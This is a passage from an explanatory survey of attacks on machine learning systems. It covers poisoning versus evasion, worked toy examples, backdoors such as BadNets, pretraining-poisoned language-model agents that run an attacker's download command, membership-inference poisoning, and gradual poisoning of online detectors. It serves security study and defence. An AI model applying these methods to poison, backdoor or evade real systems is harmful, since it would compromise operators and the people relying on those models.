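| Biggio and Roli, 2017 | poisoning | evasion | model extraction, model inversion |
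| *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, 2019 | data poisoning, backdoors | test-time evasion | reverse engineering |

*A Taxonomy and Survey of Attacks Against Machine Learning* (Pitropakis, Panaousis and colleagues, 2019) recognised only two types of attack, poisoning and evasion, and gave them the old Berkeley definitions of causative and exploratory attacks. Its definition of evasion combines the 2010 wording with the 2006 idea of discovering information. By that definition, an attacker who copies a model through queries and never causes an error would count as evading it, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the word.

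### What the newer terms show and hide

The newer terms are easier to understand, and separating evasion from extraction is an improvement because the attacks harm different people and call for different defences. A successful evasion harms whoever relies on the model's answer, extraction harms the model's owner, and membership inference harms the person whose data was used to train the model. An operator can make extraction harder by restricting queries or giving less precise answers, but this would have done little to stop the attacker in the PDF experiments, who could train a good substitute without querying the detector.

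However, when an attack combines poisoning and evasion, asking which of the two it is is less useful than asking whether the attacker influences training. The watch seller in the Berkeley example poisons a filter to evade it later, and an attacker who floods a network with traffic before a denial-of-service attack does the same. A defender who tests a model against poisoned training data and altered inputs separately may never test them together.

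Biggio and Roli's newer classification also leaves out an attack that Huang and colleagues described, in which the attacker plants training examples to expose other people's data. Their table of attacks has an empty cell for privacy violations through the training data. The table is explicitly simplified, but a reader who learned the subject from it could easily conclude that poisoning only causes errors.

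The terms "training time" and "test time" are also hard to apply to systems that retrain. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* says that poisoning takes place during training, but also that it can target classifiers "re-trained on data collected during test time". Papernot and colleagues likewise describe attackers who slowly alter an online learner by submitting inputs while it is running. The Berkeley question still has a clear answer in these cases, because the attacker influences what the system learns.

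## What difference does it make whether the model or the input is changed?

A spammer may try to get an advertisement past a filter either by disguising the advertisement or by corrupting the filter's training data. These two attacks differ in how hard they are to compute, who they harm, and what the operator can do about them afterwards.

### Two optimisation problems

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put both attacks into a common notation. Slightly simplified, the evasion problem is:

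Choose x′ to maximise ℓ(y, x′, w), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers such as pixel values or word counts, and y is its correct label. The attacker's altered version is x′, and w stands for the model's weights. The penalty ℓ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The last part limits the size of the change to ε, because a sales pitch altered too much would no longer sell the product. The attacker can vary only x′, while w stays fixed.

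The poisoning problem has a second problem inside it:

Choose P to maximise L(V, w\*), where w\* is the w that minimises L(T ∪ P, w)

P is the set of poison examples, usually limited in size, and T is the clean training data. L adds up the penalty ℓ over a set of examples, so w\* is the set of weights the learner reaches when it trains on T and P together. V is a set of correctly labeled examples that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. It might contain ordinary mail, if the aim is to make a filter useless, or a single advertisement. To judge a candidate P, the attacker needs to know which model would result from training on it.

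An evader who knows w can calculate the gradient of ℓ, which shows how the penalty responds to a small change in each part of x′, and then move x′ in the direction that raises it fastest. Each step takes only a few times as much work as classifying the message. The poisoner's gradient is harder to obtain because a poison example affects V only through the weights:

gradient of L(V, w\*) with respect to P = (∂w\*/∂P)ᵀ ∇L(V, w\*)

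The second factor measures how errors on V change with the weights, which is easy to calculate. The first measures how the trained weights would shift if the poison changed slightly. For simple learners such as support vector machines, a formula gives this shift, because training ends at a point where the slope of the training penalty is zero, and the weights have to move with the poison to keep it at zero. But the formula involves a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries.

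Training a neural network on the same data can produce different final weights, depending on the starting weights and the order of the examples. An exact gradient therefore requires working backwards through the entire training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most direct way to do this would take terabytes of storage even for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The attacker also has to repeat the work. The algorithm in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) resets and retrains the model every time it updates the poison.

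### A filter with one threshold

Suppose a filter gives each message a suspicion score. Its training data contains three benign messages, scored 1, 2 and 3, and three malicious ones, scored 7, 8 and 9. The learner sets the threshold at 5, midway between the benign average of 2 and the malicious average of 8, and the filter blocks every message that scores 5 or more. An attacker wants to send a message that scores 6.

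The evader rewrites the message until it scores 4.9, and it passes. The threshold is still 5.

The poisoner leaves the message unchanged and gets four others into the training data, each scored 6 and labeled benign. The benign average rises to (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 6) / 7, or about 4.29, and the threshold moves to about 6.14. The original message now passes. Training here means calculating two averages, so the poisoner can solve the inner problem by hand. One poison message would move the threshold to 5.5, two to 5.8, and three to exactly 6, which is still slightly too low.

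A message closer to the threshold is easier to get through by either method. One that scored 5.5 would need a smaller disguise, or two poison messages instead of four. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that, in more complex models, inputs whose predicted label keeps changing during training should be easier to poison.

More clean data makes the poisoner's task harder. If there are n benign messages with an average score of 2, and the poisoner adds k messages scored 6, the benign average becomes (2n + 6k) / (n + k). The threshold rises above 6 only if this average is above 4, which requires k to be greater than n. The poisoner therefore needs 4 messages against 3 clean ones, and 301 against 300. If the poison messages are scored 10, fewer are needed, but the number must still exceed n/3. The evader has to lower one score by 1.1 regardless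 of how much data the filter was trained on.

This proportional growth comes from the averaging, and other learners can behave differently. For example, some attacks on language models need roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set is.

### What changes in practice

The evader gets one message through, and the filter still blocks everyone else's messages that score 6. The poisoner changes the filter for everybody, so any message that scores between 5 and 6.14 now passes, including those from rival spammers who had no part in the attack. Evasion can still do large-scale harm, since the evader may send the same disguised message to a million people. The two attacks can also work together. A message that scores 7 has to lose more than 2 points to pass the original filter, but losing less than 1 point is enough to pass the poisoned one.

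Poison keeps working as long as it makes up enough of the training data. If the operator adds 30 clean benign messages with an average score of 2, the threshold falls to about 5.22 and the filter blocks the message scored 6 again. Further training of a language model might have a similar effect. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "persistence" for how well an attack survives such changes, including fine-tuning on clean data. An evader's trick affects only the messages that use it, but it can be reused until the filter changes.

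The poisoner also has to wait, because the four poison messages do nothing until the operator retrains the filter, whereas a disguised message works on arrival. In the meantime, somebody may notice the poison messages or label them correctly. If all four enter the training data labeled as malicious, the malicious average drops to about 6.86 and the threshold to about 4.43, which makes the filter stricter than before the attack.

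An evader who doesn't know the threshold can find it by trial and error. Sending versions scored 5.9, 5.8 and so on gets one through by the eleventh attempt. Vassilev and colleagues call the ability to send inputs and see the model's outputs "query access", and many evasion attacks need nothing more. A poisoner can see the result of at most one attempt per training run. Someone who inserts three messages when four are needed will discover the mistake only after the filter has retrained, perhaps a week later. The poisoner can instead rehearse on a home-made copy of the system. Fendley and colleagues point out that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can run such experiments. This assumption probably makes the attacks look more reliable than they would be against an unfamiliar system.

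The operator can respond to the evader by labeling the disguised message malicious and adding it to the training data. This lowers the threshold to about 4.61, so the filter will block that message next time. But the evader can then aim for 4.6, so the operator has fixed one error without removing the underlying weakness.

Undoing a poisoning attack means finding the poison, deleting it and retraining. If the operator finds only two of the four poisoned messages, the threshold settles at 5.8, and messages scored between 5 and 5.8 still get through. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) studied this problem in models that attackers had trained to react to a hidden trigger. Retraining without the discovered poison removed only 40.68 percent of the poison's effect, because the remaining examples taught the new model the same trigger. A method that adjusted the existing model's weights removed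 93.72 percent.

Adjusting a model in this way, to remove the influence of particular examples, is called machine unlearning. It is also attractive because retraining from scratch takes a lot of computation, as *Delta-Influence* (2024) points out. But it isn't dependable. *MUBox* (2025) found that unlearning's success varied significantly with the type of attack, even assuming that the operator had already identified the poisoned data.

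### Why both attacks transfer

Attacks prepared on a substitute model often work on the real target, as they did in the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues. Demontis and colleagues studied why this happens and found that much the same analysis applies to both evasion and poisoning.

For a small change of size ε, they showed that the increase in the target's penalty is approximately

ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

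where g is the gradient of the target's penalty with respect to the input, and θ is the angle between this gradient and the substitute's. An attack therefore transfers well if the target is sensitive to small changes and if the two models are sensitive to changes in the same direction. If the gradients are at right angles, the attack achieves nothing. For poisoning, the same expression holds when g describes how the target's errors on clean data respond to a change in a poison example.

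A third factor is how much the substitute's penalties vary when it is trained on different samples of the same kind of data. If they vary a lot, the attacker may exploit a quirk of the substitute that the target doesn't share.

In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained target models to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s on 5,900 images, and trained substitute models on 5,900 other images without sending the targets any queries. Evasion attacks transferred about as well when the substitutes had a fifth of that data. For poisoning, they trained models on 500 images and added up to 125 poisoned ones. Models with a stronger penalty on complexity resisted both attacks better than models of the same type with a weaker penalty, so a stronger penalty is one of the few precautions that help against both training-time and test-time attacks.

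Evaders generally did best with a simple substitute model, whose smooth, stable gradients resembled those of many targets. Poisoners generally did best with a substitute about as complex as the target, although a smaller experiment on photographs of faces showed no significant difference between simple and complex substitutes. This fits the two optimisation problems, since an evader needs to know roughly where the target's boundary lies, while a poisoner needs to know how new training examples will move it.

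Demontis and colleagues could test neural networks only with poisoned data prepared on simpler models, and the data prepared on the simplest linear models had little effect. They considered it an open problem to design an efficient attack that lowers a neural network's overall accuracy through its training data.

### Adversarial examples as poison

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, avoided the inner problem. They trained a network on clean images, kept its weights fixed, and altered every training image slightly so that this network would misclassify it, which is an ordinary evasion attack. They then trained new networks on the altered images with their original, correct labels.

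On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 94.56 percent to 6.25 percent, which is worse than guessing. No pixel value had changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy only to 90.52 percent. The new networks learned to classify the altered images almost perfectly but failed on the clean originals.

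Fowl and colleagues attributed this to patterns in the alterations. When an attacker changes a picture of a dog so that a network classifies it as a cat, the change adds faint patterns that networks associate with cats. A new network trained on this picture with the label "dog" learns to associate those patterns with dogs, and later misclassifies real cats as dogs. To test the explanation, the group relabeled each altered image with the wrong category that the first network had assigned it. Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25 to 75.69 percent, so the alterations contained useful information about the wrong category.

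However, poison doesn't need to contain such information to work. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that even a simple linear model could predict each image's label from the alterations alone. It was right for 91.5 to 100 percent of the alterations made with Fowl's method, whereas a linear model trained on the clean images labeled only 49.9 percent of those same images correctly. A network that uses the alterations as a shortcut learns little about the images themselves. Yu and colleagues then generated artificial patterns that also revealed the labels. This took a few seconds and didn't require attacking any network, and the patterns were about as harmful as the original alterations.

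Fowl's attack works as sabotage only if the attacker controls nearly all the training data. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, the network reached 85.34 percent accuracy, slightly more than the 82.30 percent it reached when trained on those clean images alone. Using a similar method, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) found in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that accuracy collapsed only when more than 80 percent of the images were altered, and they attributed this to the shortage of clean images. The altered images were almost useless for training, but they did not stop the network from learning from the clean ones.

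Making data useless can be an aim in itself. Fowl and colleagues suggested that a social media company could alter its users' photos before publishing them, so that nobody could train a face recognition system on them. Researchers call such data "unlearnable examples". This reverses the usual roles, and Liu and colleagues call the person who poisons the data the defender and the person who collects it without permission the attacker.

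The protection is fairly easy to remove. Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of a network trained on Fowl's poison from about 19 to 79 percent by compressing the images as medium-quality JPEG files. Fowl and colleagues had already reached 83 percent with adversarial training, a defence against evasion in which the learner repeatedly generates new adversarial examples and learns to classify them correctly. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and on the much larger ImageNet collection it can reduce a network's accuracy on clean images from 76 to 48 percent. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) also found that existing protection methods fail against models that learn several tasks at once.

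Few developers now train an image model from scratch, which weakens the protection further. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six other methods on a network already trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84 percent after further training on clean images and between 23 and 83 percent after training on protected ones, because what it had learned from ImageNet let it avoid many of the shortcuts. Their own method reduced accuracy to 14 percent by returning to the two-level problem and simulating several steps of the victim's training before each adjustment to the images.

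A year earlier, Engstrom and colleagues had made the exact gradient much easier to calculate. Their algorithm saves a few snapshots of a training run and repeats short stretches of training to reconstruct the other steps, rather than storing them all. For a run of 1,000 steps divided into tenths, one gradient takes the equivalent of about four training runs. They used the algorithm to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 2.5 percent, and accuracy fell from 92 to 78 percent. The best earlier attack had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same conditions.

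Unlike Fowl's alterations, these had no size limit. The attack also relied on a version of the learner that Engstrom and colleagues had modified to give smoother gradients, and a real attacker couldn't count on the victim using it. But the same poisoned images still reduced an ordinary learner's accuracy from 92.8 to 82.6 percent.

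## Which side do backdoors fall on?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or a rare string of characters. A backdoor attack usually has two steps. During training, the attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the desired behaviour, so that the model learns to connect them. Once the model is in use, the attacker presents the trigger. The first step is poisoning, and the second resembles evasion because the attacker alters an input to get a wrong answer.

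Even a simple spam filter can have a backdoor. Suppose an attacker sends harmless emails that contain a dozen invented words, and the operator files them as legitimate mail. After the next retraining, the filter treats each of these words as a very strong sign of legitimate mail, and the attacker can add them all to any advertisement. This is a good-word attack, but the attacker creates the words, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of test messages to find suitable ones. Nobody else uses the invented words, so the filter works about as well as before on everyone else's mail, and the operator has little reason to suspect anything.

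### A sticker on a stop sign

The best-known early example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training a neural network could take weeks on many processors, so users often paid someone else to do it or downloaded a finished model. *BadNets* assumes that this supplier is the attacker. The user tests the delivered network on private images and rejects it if its accuracy is too low, so the backdoor must preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

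Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 images of American traffic signs, in three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They then added copies of the training images with a small picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower pasted onto the sign, and labeled the altered stop signs as speed limits. When a stop sign carried the picture used in training, the resulting networks classified it as a speed limit 90 to 94 percent of the time. On clean images, the network with the yellow-square backdoor had an average accuracy of 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a network without a backdoor. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled it a speed limit with 95 percent confidence.

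Some neurons near the end of the network responded only when the sticker was present, and further training did not remove them. The group retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean images. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9 percent of ordinary signs and 61.6 percent of signs with the trigger.

Clean data can even help the attacker, although in the one-threshold filter, adding clean messages diluted the poison until it no longer worked. For some backdoors in language models, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that poisoned examples had little or no effect by themselves but worked once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poison and almost disappeared when every example was poisoned. Presumably the model needs examples without the trigger to learn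 that the trigger matters.

### Triggers that the victim supplies

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argued in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that backdoors triggered by a pixel pattern are strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because the attacker has to interfere with training and also alter the input, while altering the input alone would be enough to fool an unmodified network. This is true only as long as networks remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to outlast that vulnerability, since networks normally treat inputs with certain properties differently. A sticker like the one in BadNets is also easier to use than an adversarial example, because the attacker can put it on any stop sign without calculating anything.

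Bagdasaryan and colleagues preferred what they called semantic backdoors, whose triggers already occur in the world. For example, an image classifier might label every purple car as a bird. They imagined an attacker who wants self-driving cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. An attacker using adversarial examples would have to alter hundreds of billboards, but a semantic backdoor requires no further action after training.

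Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared both types of trigger in language models that operate a computer by typing commands. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix, and stated that the trigger called for a certain command. This command downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change what the backdoor does at any time without modifying the model again.

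One trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place in text the model will read. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on computers at Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers worked. Hu and colleagues gave the largest model 32 attempts at each task. It issued the malicious command at least once in 10.5 percent of tasks with the punctuation marks and in 92.7 percent of tasks with the file path, although none of the test paths had appeared in the poisoned training data. A single attempt would succeed less often, but an attacker who targets a busy system gets many attempts. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples.

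The trigger can also be a person's natural voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech recognition models to respond to one speaker, using as little as two minutes of real recordings supplemented by cloned speech. On recordings of the actor Judi Dench that the models had not been trained on, one model replaced her words with the attacker's text in 90.2 percent of clips and another did so in 97.0 percent. The attacker needs control over fine-tuning but does not need to alter the victim's recordings afterwards.

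Fendley and colleagues call a trigger that leaves the test input unchanged an identity trigger. An attack that uses one is easy to classify because the attacker only influences training. Attacks that also require the attacker to act later are harder to classify.

### Are backdoors the only attacks that need both steps?

Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as "the only attacks in the literature" that require control of both training data and test data. This suggests that backdoors are both training-time and test-time attacks, and that other attacks belong to only one of these categories.

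The causative game of Barreno and colleagues already gave the attacker both powers: A_T to plant the examples with the trigger, and A_E to present the trigger to the finished model. On this reading, a backdoor planted through the training data is an ordinary causative attack, even if the attacker also needs A_E. Many researchers use the newer vocabulary in the same way. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) treats backdoor poisoning as a subclass of data poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues themselves discuss backdoors in their chapter on poisoning.

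The claim that backdoors are unique is also doubtful. The 2006 red herring attack on Polygraph is almost a backdoor in reverse, since the malicious code evades detection when the planted features are absent. The attacker therefore has to control the code's features both during and after training.

Some privacy attacks also need two steps. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studied attackers who attempt membership inference, for instance to learn whether a model was trained on data from a certain patient in a medical trial. The attacker adds poisoned examples to the data before training, then queries the trained model.

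The idea is easiest to see with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. Suppose the classifier uses five neighbours, and an attacker wants to know whether the training data contains a certain patient's record, correctly labelled "ill". The attacker adds four copies of the record, two labelled "ill" and two labelled "healthy", plus a slightly different fifth record labelled "healthy". The attacker then has the classifier label the patient's record.

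- If the real record is in the data, the five nearest neighbours are the five identical records, and "ill" wins by three votes to two.
- If it is not, the neighbours are the attacker's five records, and "healthy" wins by three votes to two.

The answer therefore reveals whether the record was there, as long as no other record is as similar as the attacker's fifth. Adding only correct copies would be useless because the classifier would then return "ill" in both cases.

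For neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues added mislabeled copies of the target image to the training data. The network learns the wrong label, so a correctly labeled original, if the data includes one, has an unusually large effect. On CIFAR-10, an existing attack identified 7 percent of the images that had been in the training data while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of those that had not. Eight mislabeled copies of each target raised the share identified to 59 percent. Among the 5 percent of images that had been hardest to detect, four copies raised the success rate from 0.1 to 43 percent. In another experiment, extracting a secret six-digit number from a language model took a median of 9,018 guesses without poisoning and 230 with 64 poisoned sentences.

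This does not strictly refute Vassilev and colleagues, who list the ability to query a model separately from the ability to alter test inputs. The attacker in *Truth Serum* queries the model on the target example without altering it. But the attack still depends on access before and after training, so backdoors are not unusual in needing both. The Berkeley game allows both steps, since A_E may include queries, but it measures the attacker's success by the cost of the model's answers rather than by what they reveal.

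### Changing the model without touching the data

An attacker who can edit a model's weights doesn't need poisoned data to plant a backdoor. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) looked for neurons they could remove without making the network less accurate. They increased the weights leading into those neurons until the neurons responded very differently to images with and without the trigger, then connected them to the output for the label they wanted.

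Suppose a neuron has a value of 1 for ordinary images and 2 for images with the trigger. The attacker multiplies its value by 10, subtracts 10 and treats anything negative as zero, so it is now 0 for ordinary images and 10 for images with the trigger. The network scores a stop sign 8 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit". If the attacker adds the neuron's value to the "speed limit" score, nothing changes for the ordinary sign, but with the trigger, "speed limit" wins 12 to 8. The zero also protects the backdoor, because training on clean images barely changes the weights around a neuron that is inactive on them.

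Across four image collections, these backdoors worked at least 96 percent of the time and reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points at most. The attackers needed only about 100 sample images to choose the neurons. They did not need access to the original training data, so a defender who inspected that data would find nothing wrong with it.

Tampered weights can also expose private data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack called Privacy Backdoors, which has no trigger in the usual sense. The attacker takes a pretrained language model, makes it memorise certain texts and releases it. A victim then fine-tunes the model on private data. The model partly forgets the memorised texts unless they also occur in that data, so the attacker can query it to find out which of the texts the private data contains.

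Federated learning, in which many participants train a model together without sharing their data, gives attackers another way to change a model. A server sends the current model to some of the participants, such as people's phones. Each participant trains it on its own data and sends back the changes to the weights, and the server adds the average change to the shared model. A dishonest participant can send any numbers, including ones that no training on any data would produce.

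Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this to replace the shared model with one of their own. Suppose 100 participants take part in a round, and the attacker wants to raise a weight from 0.5 to 0.7. A change of 0.2 would shrink to 0.002 in the average, so the attacker sends a change of 20, which averages to 0.2. The other participants' changes do little to offset this if they are small or cancel each other out. In a next-word prediction experiment with 80,000 participants, the attacker needed to control only 8 of them for the backdoor to work half the time, compared with 400 for an attacker who could only poison the participants' data.

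The 2010 definition of causative attacks refers to "control over training data", which describes neither the edited weights nor the inflated update. In the same paper's introduction, Barreno and colleagues write more broadly of attacks that "alter the training process", which includes the inflated update but not weights edited after training. They also describe an exploratory attacker as one who doesn't influence the learned classifier, so neither attack is exploratory. Leaving aside backdoors planted through the context, which change no weights, backdoors that come from data fit clearly into the Berkeley division, while those that come from direct access to the model fit only approximately.

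"Training-time attack" covers both if it means any attack before the model is put to use, but the difference matters to defenders because screening the data can stop only one of them. Fendley and colleagues therefore distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker modifies the training procedure, and Vassilev and colleagues list control of the model separately from control of the training data. In federated learning the two can be hard to tell apart, because someone who trains honestly on false data and someone who invents an update both send the server a list of numbers. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the total of these lists, so the server cannot inspect either one.

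## What happens when a system keeps learning while it is in use?

Normal network traffic changes over time, so many intrusion detectors are online learners, which keep training while in use. Every input to such a system is also a possible training example, so an attacker who can send inputs needs no separate access to the training data. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that an online learner by definition changes its predictions over time, which gives an adversary a chance to shape the change. They also warned that gradual attacks of this kind may be hard to detect.

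### A sphere that follows its data

The 2006 paper works out how much effort one such attack takes. The analysis grew out of an oversight that Nelson describes in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). Nelson and several colleagues had built a system that looked for email viruses by watching outgoing mail, without considering that its training data might contain malicious examples. Nelson then analysed a simpler detector to find out how serious the oversight was.

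The simpler detector treats each event as a point in space, with one coordinate for each thing it measures, such as the length of an email or the number of attachments. It calculates the mean of its training points and draws a sphere of fixed radius around it. Points inside the sphere count as normal and those outside as anomalies. At each retraining, the detector adds all the points it has accepted to its training data and moves the centre of the sphere to the new mean. It discards the points it rejected and never removes old points from the training data.

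An attacker wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion, which it currently rejects because the intrusion lies outside the sphere. The attacker sends a harmless point at the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion. The detector accepts this point, and the next retraining moves the sphere a little towards the intrusion, so the attacker can place the next point further out. Each point must get past the current model, as in evasion, and also changes the next model, as in poisoning.

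Suppose the attacker has sent Mᵢ points in total by the end of round i. The new points in that round lie one radius ahead of the centre and make up a share (Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁) / Mᵢ of the data, so the centre moves by that share of a radius. Points sent early bring the intrusion closer at once, but they also weigh the centre down and make it harder to move later. Barreno and colleagues showed that the best compromise is to multiply the total by the same factor in every round. With M points over T rounds, the sphere then moves by

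D = T − (T − 1) · M^(−1/(T−1))

where D is measured in radii. With 16 points and five rounds, the total should double each time, which means batches of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The table gives distances from the original centre, in radii.

| Round | New points | Position of new points | Centre after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
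| 5 | 8 | 3.5 | 3 |

The same 16 points would move the centre only 1.94 radii in two rounds, and one radius if the attacker sent them all at once. An attacker with unlimited time does best by sending one point per round, which moves the centre 3.38 radii in 16 rounds. Nelson found that the problem is equivalent to stacking blocks to reach as far as possible over an edge. A stack can overhang by any distance, but each further step takes many more blocks, and the same is true of moving the sphere. Moving it by D radii takes at least e^(D−1) points, however many rounds the attacker uses, so ten radii takes more than 8,100 points.

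The first point in the table moves the centre by a full radius because this version of the model starts with no clean data at all. If the detector has already learned from N clean points, the attacker needs at least

N(e^D − 1)

points. With 1,000 clean points, that is about 105 to move the sphere a tenth of a radius, 1,718 for one radius and 19,086 for three.

These figures assume a very powerful attacker, who knows the algorithm and its current state and supplies every point that arrives once the attack has begun. A real detector would keep receiving normal traffic, which would pull the centre back. But the model also helps the defender by assuming that the detector keeps all its past data. After a few years, neither an attacker nor legitimate changes in traffic can move the centre much, yet following those legitimate changes was the reason for using an online learner. Nelson concluded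 that the model lacked a realistic policy for retraining.

### The cost of forgetting

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, studied the same detector with a limited memory. It stores n points and drops old data whenever it accepts a new point. In the simplest version, it removes one point's worth of weight from the current mean. Each attack point then moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, regardless of how many came before it. Since i attack points move the centre by i/n radii, the number of points an attacker needs grows linearly with the distance instead of exponentially.

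| Displacement in radii | Attack points needed, unlimited memory | Attack points needed, memory of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Dropping a random old point gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point closest to the new one, which keeps the remembered points more varied. In simulations, the attacker still progressed linearly. Progress was slow when each point had few coordinates, but with many coordinates it approached the speed of the attack on the simplest version.

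The outlook for the defender is better if the attacker controls only part of the incoming data. Let ν be the attacker's share. Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected displacement then never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts. The reason is a balance of forces. An attack point always lies one radius ahead of the centre. Normal points lie, on average, at the original centre, so they pull the sphere back harder the further it has moved. At a displacement of D, the two cancel out when ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D. An attacker who supplies 5 percent of the data can move the sphere by about 0.05 radii, one who supplies 20 percent by 0.25, and one who supplies half by a full radius. An intrusion further away than that stays out of reach. With unlimited memory and full control of the data, by contrast, a sufficiently persistent attacker always succeeds in the end.

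The proof assumes the detector accepts every normal point. A sphere that has moved half a radius would probably start to reject normal points on the side it has moved away from, and those points pull it back most strongly. The real limit may therefore be looser than the formula's. Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on 2,950 ordinary web server requests and 69 attacks of 20 kinds, and reported that the bounds were tight. Based on this result, an operator would probably gain more from limiting how much of the training data any one outsider can supply than from a longer memory.

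### Boiling the frog

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, tested gradual poisoning on a more realistic detector, which Huang and colleagues later described in their denial-of-service case study. They simulated the attacks using traffic data recorded every five minutes on 54 links of the Abilene research network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the data vary most. Four directions account for most of the variation in normal traffic, and the detector raises an alarm when they leave too much of a new measurement unexplained.

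As in that case study, the attacker prepares by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along the route the planned attack will take. One effective method is to add chaff only when the link is busier than average, and to add more the busier it is. This exaggerates the natural swings in traffic along the route, so one of the four directions turns towards that route.

The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after deleting everything that the old detector flagged. The group's "Boiling Frog" attack gets around this by starting with a little chaff and adding more each week. The detector that filters this week's traffic has already learned from last week's chaff, so it lets most of the new chaff through. When the attacker increased the traffic on the target links by 5 percent a week, the share of denial-of-service attacks that the detector missed rose from 3.67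 to 50 percent in three weeks. With increases of 15 percent a week, it rose to more than 70 percent.

The detector rejected only about 5 percent of the chaff under the slower schedules. Under the fastest one it rejected much more at first, but the rate fell to the same level after about a month. To reach a 50 percent success rate in a single week, the attacker would have had to raise average traffic by roughly 18 percent. An increase of 5 percent a week compounds to nearly as much, about 16 percent by the third week, but helps the attacker because no week looks very different from the one before.

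Rubinstein and colleagues ran the multi-week experiments on simulated traffic modelled on one real week, because the six months of real Abilene data changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. They argued that steady simulated traffic should be easy for the detector, so its failure there is stronger evidence against it. That is reasonable, but the percentages were measured on traffic that varied less than the real network's.

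Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the standard deviation, the measure of variation that PCA relies on, with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, changing the 5 to 100 raises the standard deviation from about 1.6 to about 44 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which the median absolute deviation is largest and also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, so a minority of extreme measurements has little influence on what it learns. According to Rubinstein and colleagues, poisoning had little effect on the new detector, which performed about as well as the old one when there was no attack. The group had reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) that an easier remedy, giving the old detector more directions to work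 with, offered no useful protection.

Gradual poisoning does not work against every online learner. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied detectors for industrial control systems that use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal sensor readings. The detector flags readings that it reconstructs badly. It resisted poisoning for all ten attacks tested. One possible reason is that physical processes constrain the sensor readings. For example, water flowing into a tank has to raise its level, so an attacker has less freedom to invent readings that are slightly abnormal but still plausible.

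### When the poison arrives

Many online learners take a small step towards each new example, so the order of the data matters a great deal, whereas it makes no difference to a learner that simply averages everything it has seen. If a learner moves its running average a tenth of the way towards every new value, the last value has a weight of 10 percent in the result, and a value that arrived 50 steps earlier has a weight of only about 0.05 percent.

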